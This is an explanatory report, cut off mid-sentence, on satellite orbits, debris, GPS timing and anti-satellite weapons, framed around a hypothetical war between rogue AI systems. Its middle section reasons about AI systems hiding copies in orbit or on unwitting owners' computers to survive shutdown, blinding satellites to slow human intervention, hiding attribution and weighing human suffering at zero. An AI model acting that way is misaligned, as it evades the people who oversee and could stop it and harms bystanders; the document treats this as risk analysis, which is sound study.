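# Anti-satellite warfare, orbital debris and the loss of satellite timing in a conflict between AI systems

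## Which satellites do people depend on, and where do they orbit?

Anti-satellite warfare is the use of force, interference or sabotage against spacecraft orbiting the Earth. It affects people on the ground because satellites carry internet traffic and television, photograph the weather and the land, and broadcast the signals that phones and ships use to work out their position. These signals also set the clocks of phone networks, power grids and financial markets, usually to within a microsecond (a millionth of a second). An attack can cut off such services directly, and it can also leave debris that stays in orbit and may hit other satellites long after the fighting has stopped.

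A conflict between AI systems means that two or more of them, pursuing aims their makers did not intend, use force or sabotage against each other while humans are bystanders. No such conflict has happened, so any statement about its effects in orbit is an inference from weapon tests, debris models, clock engineering and past outages.

### Low, medium and geostationary orbit

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. Satellites in higher orbits move more slowly and take longer to circle the Earth. At 550 km, a satellite moves at about 7.6 km/s and completes an orbit in an hour and a half. At 20,200 km it moves at 3.9 km/s and takes twelve hours, and at 35,786 km it takes a day.

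The altitude limits in the table follow the European Space Agency's annual *Space Environment Report* (ESA, 2026). The satellite counts come from Jonathan's Space Pages, where the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell keeps a running census. Its *Satellite statistics* (2026) lists 17,316 working satellites on 26 November 2026, 94% of them in low orbit. The figures for the two higher regions are from a February breakdown on the same site, and the geostationary figure includes every satellite that circles the Earth about once a day, including some on tilted orbits.

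| Region | Altitude | Working satellites in 2026 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | Below about 2,000 km | About 16,270 | Internet and phone links, imaging, crewed stations |
| Medium Earth orbit | From there up to geostationary orbit | About 270 | Navigation and timing |
| Geostationary orbit | About 35,800 km, above the equator | About 570 | Television, weather, missile warning |

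According to *What floats around, comes around*, an explainer from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, a satellite in low orbit must stay above about 160 km or the air will drag it down beyond recovery. Above about 2,000 km, particles in the inner radiation belt threaten its electronics. Between those limits, it is close enough to take sharp photographs and for radio signals to make the round trip in milliseconds. But each satellite covers only a small patch of ground and crosses the sky in minutes, so unbroken service requires hundreds or thousands of them.

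That is why the number of satellites has risen so fast. According to Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham, low orbit gained nearly 12,000 working satellites in the five years to July 2026. Most belong to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX, which had 11,177 in November, nearly two thirds of all working satellites. The American satellite industry's trade association reported 62% more satellite broadband subscribers worldwide than in 2024 (SIA, 2026). *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) notes that companies have plans for over 1.8 million more satellites. Some of these would be orbital data centres, built to run computing workloads in space.

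Medium orbit is almost empty by comparison, but it holds the main navigation satellites, so the number of satellites in an orbit is a poor guide to how much people rely on them. ESA counted 4,409 new payloads in 2025, and the average month's launches carried more than the total number of working satellites in medium orbit. SpaceNexus' *How Many Satellites Are in Space?* puts the American GPS satellites at 20,200 km and the European Galileo satellites at 23,222 km. Russia's GLONASS satellites and most of China's BeiDou satellites are also in medium orbit. At that height, one satellite covers more than a third of the globe, and about two dozen well-spaced satellites keep at least four above the horizon from anywhere on Earth.

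A satellite in geostationary orbit keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays above one spot on the equator, so a household dish can stay fixed in one position. One satellite can cover a continent, which suits television (New Space Economy, 2025). The orbit also suits weather satellites, which can watch the same hemisphere all day. Its drawback is delay, because a question and its answer must each travel up to the satellite and back down. Light takes nearly half a second to cover the total distance of about 143,000 km, and equipment adds further delay. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) listed 590 working satellites in geostationary orbit in May 2023, about as many as there are now. The number in low orbit has more than doubled since then, from 6,768.

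### What else is in orbit

According to ESA (2026) statistics updated on 2 November 2026, surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects in Earth orbit, of which only about 15,800 are working satellites. The rest are dead satellites, spent rocket stages, discarded parts and fragments. Everything in orbit together weighs more than 17,500 tonnes.

McDowell's catalogue is shorter than ESA's, at 35,163 objects, but the difference probably has little to do with low orbit. ESA merges American military tracking data with a Russian set, and at the end of 2025 its combined list held 11,087 objects that nobody had matched to a launch, all but 45 of them outside low orbit. Those would account for most of the difference. The two sources also disagree by about 1,500 on how many satellites still work, so any such count could be off by roughly that much.

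Tracking works down to about 10 cm in low orbit. For anything smaller, ESA has to estimate, using a statistical model with the name MASTER:

| Size | Estimate for August 2024 | Estimate for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 10 cm | 54,000 | 68,450 |
| 1 to 10 cm | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 140 million | 230 million |

The older column is from ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025) and the newer from ESA's November update. The current estimate for everything above 1 cm is nearly 1.6 million objects. ESA (2025), summarising the previous year's report, gave "over 1.2 million", along with about 40,000 tracked objects. The full report of May 2026 still uses the August 2024 estimates. Some of the rise may come from better modelling rather than new fragments, and the estimates for the smallest sizes are the least certain. The top row, for objects larger than 10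 cm, exceeds the number of tracked objects by about 21,000, so many pieces of that size are missing from the catalogue.

### Why a small fragment can destroy a satellite

The damage from a collision in orbit comes from the closing speed, which is how fast the two objects approach each other. Objects in low orbit travel at 7 to 8 km/s, and their closing speed depends on the angle at which their paths cross. Two objects moving in the same direction at the same height barely approach each other. If both move at 7.5 km/s and their paths cross at a right angle, the closing speed is 7.5 × √2, or about 10.6 km/s. In a head-on collision, it is 15 km/s.

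Take a ball of aluminium 1 cm across, which weighs about 1.4 grams, and let it hit a satellite at a right angle. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of the closing speed:

E = ½ × 0.0014 kg × (10,600 m/s)² ≈ 79,000 joules

A one-tonne car has that much energy at 45 km/h, but the fragment delivers all of it to a patch of metal the size of a fingernail. A head-on collision would double the energy. A ball 10 cm across would have a thousand times the mass, and so a thousand times the energy at the same speed.

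SIDC describes pieces between 1 and 10 cm as able to pierce the shielding of the International Space Station or destroy a satellite, yet they are too small for ground stations to track accurately. Operators can often move a satellite out of the way when they are warned about a tracked object, but they get no warning about these smaller fragments, known as untracked lethal debris.

Still smaller pieces matter because there are so many of them, with about 150 millimetre-sized pieces for every one between 1 and 10 cm. A 1 mm ball in the same collision carries about 79 joules, roughly the energy of a baseball thrown at 120 km/h, concentrated on an area no bigger than a pinhead. It can go through a thin wall and ruin something behind it, though it will not break a satellite apart. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) ranks millimetre-sized debris as the greatest risk of a mission-ending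 penetration in low orbit.

### How air drag clears low orbits

The atmosphere has no sharp upper edge. Traces of air reach well into low orbit, and anything moving through them at 7 or 8 km/s loses energy. As it does so it sinks, meets thicker air, loses energy faster and sinks faster, until it burns up. The deceleration is

a = ½ρv²C × A/m

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape (usually a little over 2), and A/m the object's cross-section divided by its mass. A flake of insulation therefore comes down sooner than a bolt from the same height. Speed hardly varies across low orbit, so for a given object nearly everything depends on density, and density drops steeply with altitude, typically by a factor of a hundred or more between 400 and 800 km. Fragments in the lowest orbits can be gone in months, while those near 800 km stay for decades. At the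 height of the navigation satellites there is practically no air, and drag clears nothing.

The effect of drag is clear in McDowell's census, which splits low orbit into a lower part, where every working Starlink flies, and an upper part. On 26 November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 14,770 working satellites and only 32 pieces of catalogued debris in the lower part. The upper part had 1,504 working satellites and 9,166 pieces of debris. Drag is not the only cause of this difference, because two of the worst break-ups on record happened at about 790 and 865 km, so their fragments started in the upper part. But thousands of satellites and rocket stages have passed through the lower part since 1957, and almost none of the debris they shed is still there.

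Objects in low orbit fall faster when the Sun is active. Solar flares and magnetic storms heat the upper atmosphere, which swells, so an object at a fixed height meets denser air. SIDC points to a clear dip in tracked debris during the solar maximum of 1989 to 1991, and to a notable thinning between 200 and 400 km during the recent one. Working satellites are subject to the same drag and must burn fuel to hold their height, so one in a very low orbit starts to come down if it loses its engine or its operator.

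### How a navigation satellite gives a receiver the time

GPS is best known for providing positions, but it is also the world's main means of distributing time accurate to within a microsecond, as Lombardi explains in *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (2021), written for the American measurement institute NIST.

Each satellite carries atomic clocks, which count the cycles of radiation from one particular transition in an atom. Since 1967 the second has been defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from one such transition in caesium-133. Ground stations compare the satellites' clocks with reference clocks on Earth and send up corrections.

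The satellite then broadcasts a signal containing the time of transmission and the satellite's position at that time. The signal travels at the speed of light. It takes about 67 thousandths of a second to reach the ground from a GPS satellite directly overhead, and longer from one near the horizon.

A receiver on a phone mast can get the correct time from one satellite, because the mast does not move and its position is already known. The receiver calculates its distance from the satellite and divides by the speed of light to get the signal's travel time. It then adds the travel time, and a small correction for the delay caused by the atmosphere, to the time stamp in the signal. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so an error of 3 metres in the mast's position shifts the clock by only about a hundredth of a microsecond.

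A phone in a moving car has a harder problem, because its position is unknown and its own cheap clock is wrong by some unknown amount. For each satellite *i* it can write down one equation:

t − tᵢ = dᵢ/c + b

Here t is the reading of the phone's clock when the signal arrives, tᵢ the time stamp, dᵢ the distance to the satellite, c the speed of light and b the error of the phone's clock. The distance depends on the phone's three coordinates, so with b there are four unknowns. Signals from four satellites give the four equations needed to solve for them. Every position fix therefore also gives the time.

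Timing equipment usually converts the satellite signal into an electrical pulse once a second, which corrects an ordinary oscillator inside the device. If the signal disappears, the oscillator runs uncorrected and slowly drifts, a state engineers call holdover.

A GPS receiver does not need to transmit anything, so one satellite can serve any number of users at no extra cost. Timing systems of this quality had been difficult to build and expensive to maintain, but Lombardi writes that they became "almost trivial to build and almost free to use" after the US Air Force declared GPS fully operational for civilian use in 1993. Manufacturers put GPS timing into nearly every type of instrument, mostly where users could not see it. Many industries then based their timing standards on the accuracy GPS could readily supply, so those standards depended on GPS from the start.

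## Why might AI systems at war attack satellites, and why might they hold back?

An AI system at war with another would have reason to attack satellites if it expected the loss to hurt its rival more than itself. It might want to destroy the rival's computers in orbit, cut the rival's communications or its view of the ground, hinder humans who could intervene, or keep everyone else out of space. The case for each motive is an inference from where AI systems run now, what satellites do and what has held states back from attacking them.

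### Computers in orbit

An AI system cannot act without working chips, so a rival's computers are the most direct target. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly expect a government that fears a rival's AI project to sabotage it, by anything from covert hacking to strikes on data centres. Those data centres are on the ground, so the argument extends to satellites only if a lot of computing moves into orbit.

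Several companies plan to move it there. The *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (March 2026) lists three of the plans. Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites. The exact sizes in the table come from Lewis.

| Plan | Satellites applied for | American licence | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | Granted in part on 25 November 2026 | None yet |
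| Starcloud | 87,996 | Not granted | Starcloud-1, about 50 kg |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | Not granted | None known |

SpaceX asked for altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, but the FCC approved none above 1,002 km, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). The company must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. It plans to launch the first in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. Chinese state media have described plans for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

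Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that each Starmind satellite would measure 70 to 75 metres. SpaceX gives the mass of each as 3 tonnes. A million of them would weigh more than 150 times as much as everything now in orbit.

In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) doubts that SpaceX will get beyond a pilot fleet, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of chips in orbit. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but his launch figures support his doubt. SpaceX says it would need thousands of launches a year. Its Starship rocket has reached orbit twice, and regulators have so far cleared it for about 145 launches a year.

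Starship can lift about 150 tonnes, according to Forethought's research note *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). That is 50 Starmind satellites, if weight is the only limit. At 145 launches a year, SpaceX could put up 7,250 satellites, so it would need nearly 14 years to reach the 100,000 that its licence requires within nine. Regulators could allow more launches.

For now, then, a rival's computing in orbit is hardly worth attacking. Even a large fleet would be an awkward target for weapons that hit one satellite at a time. The first Starmind satellite is to carry a version of Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 AI processors in its ground version. If later satellites carried about as much, it would take about 1,400 of them to match a single ground data centre with 100,000 processors. Nvidia has since announced a new platform for Starmind (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*), so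 the ratio may change. But an attacker that could reach both would do far more damage per strike by hitting the data centre.

An attack on orbital computing would make more sense if it could disable many satellites together, for instance through shared software. Cutting the satellites' connections might also be enough, since working chips are of little use to an AI system that cannot reach them. Starmind would rely mainly on laser links, some of which may run through Starlink satellites, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

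Even a small number of computers in orbit could matter, because they would make their own electricity from sunlight and no government could stop them by switching off a local power grid. An AI system trying to avoid a shutdown on the ground might keep copies of itself in orbit, which would give its rival a reason to attack those computers. This is speculation about a fleet nobody has built. The company operating the satellites could also still turn them off by command.

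### Communications, sensing and human responses

Satellites would matter in a war between AI systems because they relay communications and observe the Earth. The damage from cutting satellite communications would depend on where the rival's computers and machines were. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, so data centres could keep exchanging data without satellites, but some ships, aircraft, long-range drones and remote sites could not. An AI system that directed machines in such places would therefore lose more than one that worked entirely through the ordinary internet.

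Imaging satellites could show an AI system where its rival was building or moving equipment, and infrared satellites can detect missile launches within moments. Of everything that people would lose in low orbit, Forethought considers missile warning and observation for arms control probably the most important. It expects their loss to be destabilising because it could make a first strike more attractive. (Many missile-warning satellites are in fact in much higher orbits, so debris in low orbit would not reach them.)

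The same danger could arise between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes commitment problems among the things that can push AI agents into conflict. Two sides may both prefer peace and still fight because neither can make a promise that the other believes. Suppose each side depends on satellites to see an attack coming, and each could blind the other. Both would then have a reason to strike early, even if neither wanted war, because whoever struck second would fight blind. The paper does not discuss satellites, so this application is an inference.

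AI systems at war might disrupt satellite communications or navigation because this could slow a human response. Humans would be bystanders, but they run the power stations and chip factories and control most of the weapons. They would use satellites to find out what was happening and to coordinate action, such as shutting down the data centres involved.

Attacking navigation satellites might not slow the armed forces trying to stop an AI system. GPS jamming is common in war zones, so they have other ways to navigate, although some drones and guided bombs still depend on GPS. Civilians would bear most of the loss, including those in countries with no part in the war. An attack would also alert the whole world that something was badly wrong. An AI system that had so far escaped notice would give up its best protection, so slowing the human response is a stronger motive for a system that humans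 are already trying to stop.

### Keeping others out of space

In a note it calls rough, with tentative conclusions, Forethought considers why anyone might deliberately fill low orbit with debris. One possible reason is to defend against nuclear missiles, which spend most of their flight at those altitudes. Forethought finds this implausible for most states, because other missiles stay within the atmosphere and would avoid the debris, and because the attacker would destroy its own surveillance satellites and enrage its trading partners. An isolated state such as North Korea might care less about losing satellites or angering trading partners.

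A stranger possibility is that someone would try to keep the rest of the universe for themselves. They would first send out machines that could sustain and replicate themselves, on the Moon for example, then use debris to block other launches until no one could catch up. But it is doubtful that debris could block launches. Forethought thinks an accidental cascade of collisions would not, and that even deliberately created debris might fail to stop well-shielded spacecraft.

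An attempt to create debris could also fail because other countries would see the launches coming and could attack the launch sites, which are easy to find and hard to protect. Forethought argues that an attacker strong enough to prevent this could have taken control of the Earth directly and would not need debris.

That last argument may be weaker for an AI system than for a state, because it assumes the attacker would value ruling the Earth at least as much as leaving it. An AI system with no interest in governing people might prefer to get its machines off the Earth and delay pursuit, which could take less power than ruling the planet. It would still need self-sustaining machines first, which nobody has built.

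An AI system could also threaten to create debris. Forethought worries that a hostile actor could use this threat for blackmail, but is unsure why anyone would prefer it to other ways of causing worldwide damage. The threat would be hard to believe from an AI system that relied on satellites itself, and more convincing from one that had access to rockets but nothing in orbit.

### Hacking as the cheaper choice

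Hacking or jamming can interrupt a satellite service for a few days while leaving the satellite intact, so an attacker can avoid creating debris that stays in orbit for decades. Even an AI system with no physical weapons could attempt hacking. Hacking is also harder to trace than a missile launch, and some of its effects can be undone. These advantages lower the threshold for using it, so although it avoids debris, it could make attacks on satellite services more likely.

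How likely AI systems are to attack satellites depends partly on how good they are at breaking into computers. Security experts have long regarded GPS as a hardened military system that only the strongest cyber powers could break into, if anyone could. AI systems may be changing who could do so.

Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, has found large numbers of previously unknown flaws in critical software. Similar capabilities might let a small country without missiles that can reach orbit, or an AI system acting alone, attempt a cyberattack on satellites that once required a major cyber power.

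Satellite operators have staff who can notice an intruder, cut connections and change passwords. They can also use their own AI systems to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

To control a satellite, an intruder in an operator's office network would still have to get from there to the control centre and send commands that the spacecraft accepted, while engineers watched for odd behaviour and tried to take back control. An AI system that is good at finding software flaws may still be unable to do any of this, especially against a military system such as GPS.

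### Which restraints would bind an AI system?

A state that scatters debris in low orbit endangers its own satellites along with its enemy's. An AI system that needed satellites would face the same risk, whatever its goals. A system that planned decades ahead might be more careful than a government, because debris at 800 km could still be there when it wanted to use that orbit. A system would have less reason to hold back if it ran entirely on the ground, expected to need little from space, or believed it was about to lose.

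The threat of retaliation only deters an attacker that expects its victims to identify and hurt it, and it is harder to judge whether an AI system would expect that. A government has cities, an army and a population to protect, and everyone knows where they are. An AI system has data centres, which are just as easy to find and need enormous amounts of power, and strikes on them could cripple it. But it might have copies in several countries, some on computers whose owners didn't know about it, and then no single strike would destroy it. If it attacked by hacking, its enemies might also blame the wrong party.

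Law would do little to stop an AI system from attacking satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for damage caused by their space objects, as Newsweek notes. If an AI system took over an American satellite and rammed another with it, the claim for damages would go to the United States. The AI system is not a party to the treaty and has no money a court could seize. It might still respect the treaty if its training had given it a strong regard for law, but a system already at war against its makers' intentions is unlikely to have that regard.

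Forethought thinks the reaction of other countries would rule out a debris attack for any power that depends on trade. An AI system also depends on trade, since people generate its electricity, repair its cooling systems and make its chips. Chip-making alone draws on thousands of specialised suppliers. If the loss of satellites disrupted the economy that supplies these things, the attacker would suffer too, even if it cared nothing for anyone else.

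How strongly this restrains the AI system depends on how long it expects to need human industry. Suppose that the damage lasts m years, and that each year of it costs the AI system an amount c for as long as it still relies on people. If it expects to rely on them for T more years, and also places a value w on the harm that humans suffer each year, the cost it counts is

cost = c × min(m, T) + w × m

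If damage lasts ten years, an AI system that expects to need people throughout counts ten years of its own losses, while one that expects robots to replace people after two years counts only two. If the second system is also indifferent to human welfare, w is zero and the formula adds nothing for human suffering. A system that cares about people counts all ten years of their suffering, however soon it could do without them. The formula treats every year alike and leaves out retaliation, but it shows why indifference and early independence from people are more dangerous together than either is alone.

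A system that expected to need humans for only two more years would also have a good reason to wait, since it could then avoid almost all of the economic cost. If it attacked early and had underestimated how long it would need them, it could be left with failing chips and nobody to make new ones. Both considerations favour patience in peacetime, but in a war the rival might use the delay to strike first.

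## How can satellites be disabled, and what does each method leave behind?

An AI system could attack satellites with missiles, other spacecraft, lasers, jammers, hacking or a nuclear explosion. The method largely determines how long people on the ground go without the service. A jammed signal comes back when the jamming stops. After a missile strike, the owner has to build and launch a new satellite, and fragments of the old one may hit other satellites in the meantime.

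The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) ranks the methods similarly in the October 2026 edition of its report on threats in space. *DIA's Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026), an article from the satellite company DeepSat, describes the agency's scale as running from jamming and hacking at the reversible end to missiles and nuclear weapons at the permanent end.

The Secure World Foundation, an American research group, counts 13 countries that have or are seeking weapons that can disable satellites. The US, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). There are no public reports of an AI system controlling any of these weapons. To attack a satellite by any means other than hacking, an AI system would have to hijack a weapon, persuade people to fire one or build its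 own.

### Missiles fired from the Earth

A direct-ascent weapon is a missile that flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to its target without entering orbit itself. Above the atmosphere, the rocket releases a small vehicle with sensors, which homes in on the satellite and crashes into it. The vehicle doesn't need explosives. At a closing speed of 8 km/s, each kilogram of it carries

½ × 1 kg × (8,000 m/s)² = 32 million joules

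which is about the energy of 8 kg of TNT. The satellite breaks apart, and nothing can undo that.

The US, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists essay *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. Their tests have left thousands of catalogued fragments. No country has fired such a missile at another country's satellite.

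More countries could probably shoot down a satellite, because missile-defence interceptors use the same motors, guidance and homing vehicles as anti-satellite missiles. FAS argues that a satellite can be an easier target than a warhead, because it follows a predictable path and can hardly dodge, while a warhead may arrive at any moment among decoys. In 2008 the US destroyed a failed spy satellite with an SM-3, a naval missile-defence interceptor.

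Most of these missiles are suited to targets in low orbit. Some governments accuse others of developing versions that could reach geostationary orbit, but FAS finds no evidence that any is in service.

In 2022 the US pledged to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and the UN General Assembly backed the idea by a wide majority. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The pledge covers only tests, so it would not stop anyone from using the missiles in a war.

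In a conflict between AI systems, missiles that destroy one satellite each would best suit an attacker that wanted to remove a few important satellites, such as military imaging satellites, and did not need to keep the attack secret. They would be a poor way to take down a network as large as Starlink. An AI system would also have to deceive the launch crews or get past them some other way.

### Attacks by other spacecraft

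A co-orbital weapon is a spacecraft that attacks another satellite from orbit. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes how one could grip a satellite with a robotic arm and drag it away, spray something over its lenses or solar panels, jam its radio, shoot at it or ram it. The Soviet Union put a 23 mm cannon into orbit as early as the 1970s, and it is still the only gun publicly known to have been fired in space.

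How much debris such an attack leaves depends mainly on how fast the two objects meet. A spacecraft that slowly approaches its target in the same orbit can take hold of it gently and leave no fragments. One that rams its target from a crossing orbit could produce as many fragments as a missile would. Some of the gentler attacks are reversible. If an attacker moves a satellite to the wrong orbit, the owner may be able to bring it back, provided the satellite has enough fuel.

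A satellite built to attack others is hard to tell from one built to repair them. In 2020 the American company Northrop Grumman used one satellite to take hold of an ageing one and move it, to keep it in service. China did something similar in 2022. Inspection satellites approach others to look for damage, but they can also spy on them or practise an attack. In October 2026 a Russian military satellite approached a commercial one belonging to ICEYE US, and analysts thought it might have been rehearsing an attack. Chinese satellites have carried out increasingly sophisticated approaches in geosynchronous orbit, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*.

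Japan, France, India and Germany are responding by planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect their other satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. These could also make rivals nervous, because a bodyguard has to manoeuvre close to other spacecraft, just as an attacker does.

### American and Chinese weapons in orbit

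On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, told a conference that the US now had "on-orbit space control weapons". No American official had said so in public before. When asked on stage for more detail, he said he had chosen the phrase carefully and would not add to it, according to Smith's *Meink* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) noted that he did not disclose whether the weapons physically strike their targets.

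Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suspects that they are jammers. She told Smith that Russia and China already have jammers in orbit, and she assumes the US does too. This is only an informed guess, but jammers would create no debris, which would fit the 2022 US pledge.

China's test came the following month. Reuters first reported it on 1 December, in an article The Straits Times ran as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter said China had tested a weapon a few hundred kilometres up in late October. Two of them said the test had left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. A Pentagon official confirmed that the department knew of a Chinese space weapon test but gave no technical details, and China's embassy in Washington said it was not aware of one.

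In a second Reuters report, on 4 December, three people said that a satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at an in-flight missile launched from Earth (The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026). Reuters could not find out whether the projectile hit the missile. Independent observers noticed that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan in northern China on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed that this missile was the target (Trevithick, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, 2026).

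The next day Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said publicly that China had used a space-based payload for missile defence and had tried to mask the test by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same time, according to Dunya News' *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare* (2026). So there is now good evidence that the test took place, but most of the details still rest on anonymous sources.

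The absence of dangerous debris is weak evidence about whether the projectile hit, because a ballistic missile is not in orbit and most of its fragments would have fallen back to Earth soon afterwards. But two of the three people said that American officials also see the weapon as a threat to satellites, and if it hit one in a stable orbit, the fragments would remain in orbit.

One such satellite is of limited use because it spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth. Samson told Reuters that covering the whole planet would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors". But the US is considering fleets of hundreds or even thousands for Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. If the US or China built such a fleet, an AI system that gained control of it could attack many satellites without launching anything from the ground, which would remove some of the practical limits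 on missile attacks. This scenario is an inference about a fleet that does not exist yet, and the fleet's designers would presumably try hard to keep intruders out.

### Lasers and microwaves

A weak laser beam dazzles an imaging satellite's camera, which recovers once the beam is gone. A stronger beam can burn the detector permanently, and a very strong one might overheat solar panels or other parts. High-power microwaves enter through antennas and gaps in the casing and drive currents through the wiring, which can make the electronics restart or burn them out.

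These methods don't normally break a satellite apart. At worst, they leave a dead satellite that can't steer away from collisions. Dazzling is hard to prove, because an operator may see only a few spoiled images.

According to the DIA, China already has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit, and it could put directed-energy weapons (lasers or microwaves) into orbit by the late 2020s. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports both claims and disputes them. It quotes the military commentator Song Zhongping, who accuses Washington of exaggerating foreign threats to justify its own weapons. The DIA works for a government that is buying such weapons. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right, because the DIA has not published its evidence and China has not opened its laser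 sites to inspection.

Russia has a truck-mounted laser called Peresvet. In 2022 Yury Borisov, then deputy prime minister, said it could blind satellites up to 1,500 km away. The US fired a powerful ground-based laser at one of its own old satellites in 1997. According to press reports at the time, a much weaker tracking laser was enough to blind the satellite's camera temporarily.

An AI system could use lasers to hide something, such as the movement of equipment, from its rival's imaging satellites for a few minutes, but lasers would do little to a communications network. Clouds block most ground-based lasers, and a satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in minutes, so blinding a whole imaging fleet would take lasers at many sites.

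### Jamming and false signals

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. It can be aimed at a satellite, which then cannot pick up signals sent to it, or at receivers on the ground. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver processes as real, so it reports the wrong position or time.

Navigation signals are especially easy to drown out because they come from so far away. A signal's strength falls with the square of distance. A GPS satellite is at least 20,200 km from the receiver, so compared with a transmitter 20 km away it is at a disadvantage of

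(20,200 / 20)² ≈ 1 million

if both send with equal power in the receiver's direction. A fairly weak transmitter can therefore block reception over a wide area, although hills and the curve of the Earth limit its reach. A jammer in an aircraft or in orbit can cover more ground.

Jamming and spoofing don't damage the satellite or leave anything in orbit. Once a jammer stops, most receivers recover within minutes. Spoofing can have effects that last longer, because a receiver may show no sign of a problem while a ship sails off course or a clock drifts from the true time. The owner then has to discover the error and correct whatever relied on the false signal.

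Many countries can jam satellite signals, and several do so routinely. CSIS names Russia and Iran among those that use jamming and spoofing on a large scale. According to Karabashian's summary of the DIA's assessment, Russia also jams commercial satellite networks that support Ukraine and has declared American commercial satellites and ground terminals legitimate military targets.

Jamming has so far been regional. To jam a signal worldwide, an AI system would need transmitters in a great many places, and people could find and destroy them one by one.

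### The Viasat attack and intrusion into control networks

Hackers can attack a satellite service through customers' equipment, the operator's ground network or the satellite's own controls. The best-known case, the 2022 attack on Viasat, did not affect the satellite itself.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked Viasat's KA-SAT network, which supplied broadband across Europe from a geostationary satellite. Ukraine's armed forces were among its users. According to Viasat's account, published a month later, the hackers got into the part of the ground network that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote essential data in tens of thousands of them, so the modems could no longer connect. Viasat found no sign that the hackers had interfered with the satellite.

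Thousands of households in European countries outside Ukraine also lost their internet connection. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity because each one can run on its own, but nobody could restart one remotely after a fault, so a small problem could mean sending a technician.

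Repairs took weeks. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors by the end of March, and in April Enercon reported that more than 95% of the affected turbines were back online. In May the EU, the UK and the US blamed Russia for the attack.

The attack left no debris, and its effects on the modems were reversible. Recovery was slow because people had to repair or replace equipment at thousands of separate sites. If AI systems attacked several networks at once, the operators would compete for the same technicians and spare parts, and recovery could take much longer than it did in 2022. But a machine can keep running after it loses its satellite link, as the turbines did, at least if it is designed to run unattended.

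Gaining control of the satellite itself would be more serious. In 2011 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described two incidents in 2008 in which someone completed every step needed to command Terra, a NASA Earth-observation satellite, but sent no commands. With full control, an intruder might switch off a satellite's transmitters, which the owner could reverse after regaining control, or drain its fuel or batteries, which could disable it permanently.

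China and Russia are both developing cyberattacks on space systems, according to the DIA. Other countries and criminal groups can also break into ordinary company networks, so more groups could attempt a cyberattack than could use any other weapon in this section. It is much less clear whether any of them could take over a well-protected satellite.

### How a nuclear explosion disables satellites

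A nuclear explosion in space gives off a burst of X-rays and gamma rays but makes no blast wave, because there is almost no air to carry one. The burst can damage satellites in direct view, especially the closest ones, but most of the losses would come later, from electrons.

The radioactive remains of the bomb emit fast electrons as they decay, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them. Each trapped electron spirals around a magnetic field line. The field gets stronger where the line comes down towards the Earth, which turns the electron back, so it bounces between the northern and southern hemispheres several times a second. It also drifts around the planet about once an hour. Within a day or so, the electrons from an explosion over one ocean form a belt around the whole Earth.

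Satellites that pass through this belt carry on working at first. But the electrons leave electric charge stuck in the insulating layers of their chips, and the transistors gradually stop switching properly. The electrons also damage the crystals in solar cells, so the satellite has less and less power. Suppose a satellite can withstand ten years of natural radiation, and the explosion raises the average dose in its orbit by a factor k. It will then last for about

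10 / k years

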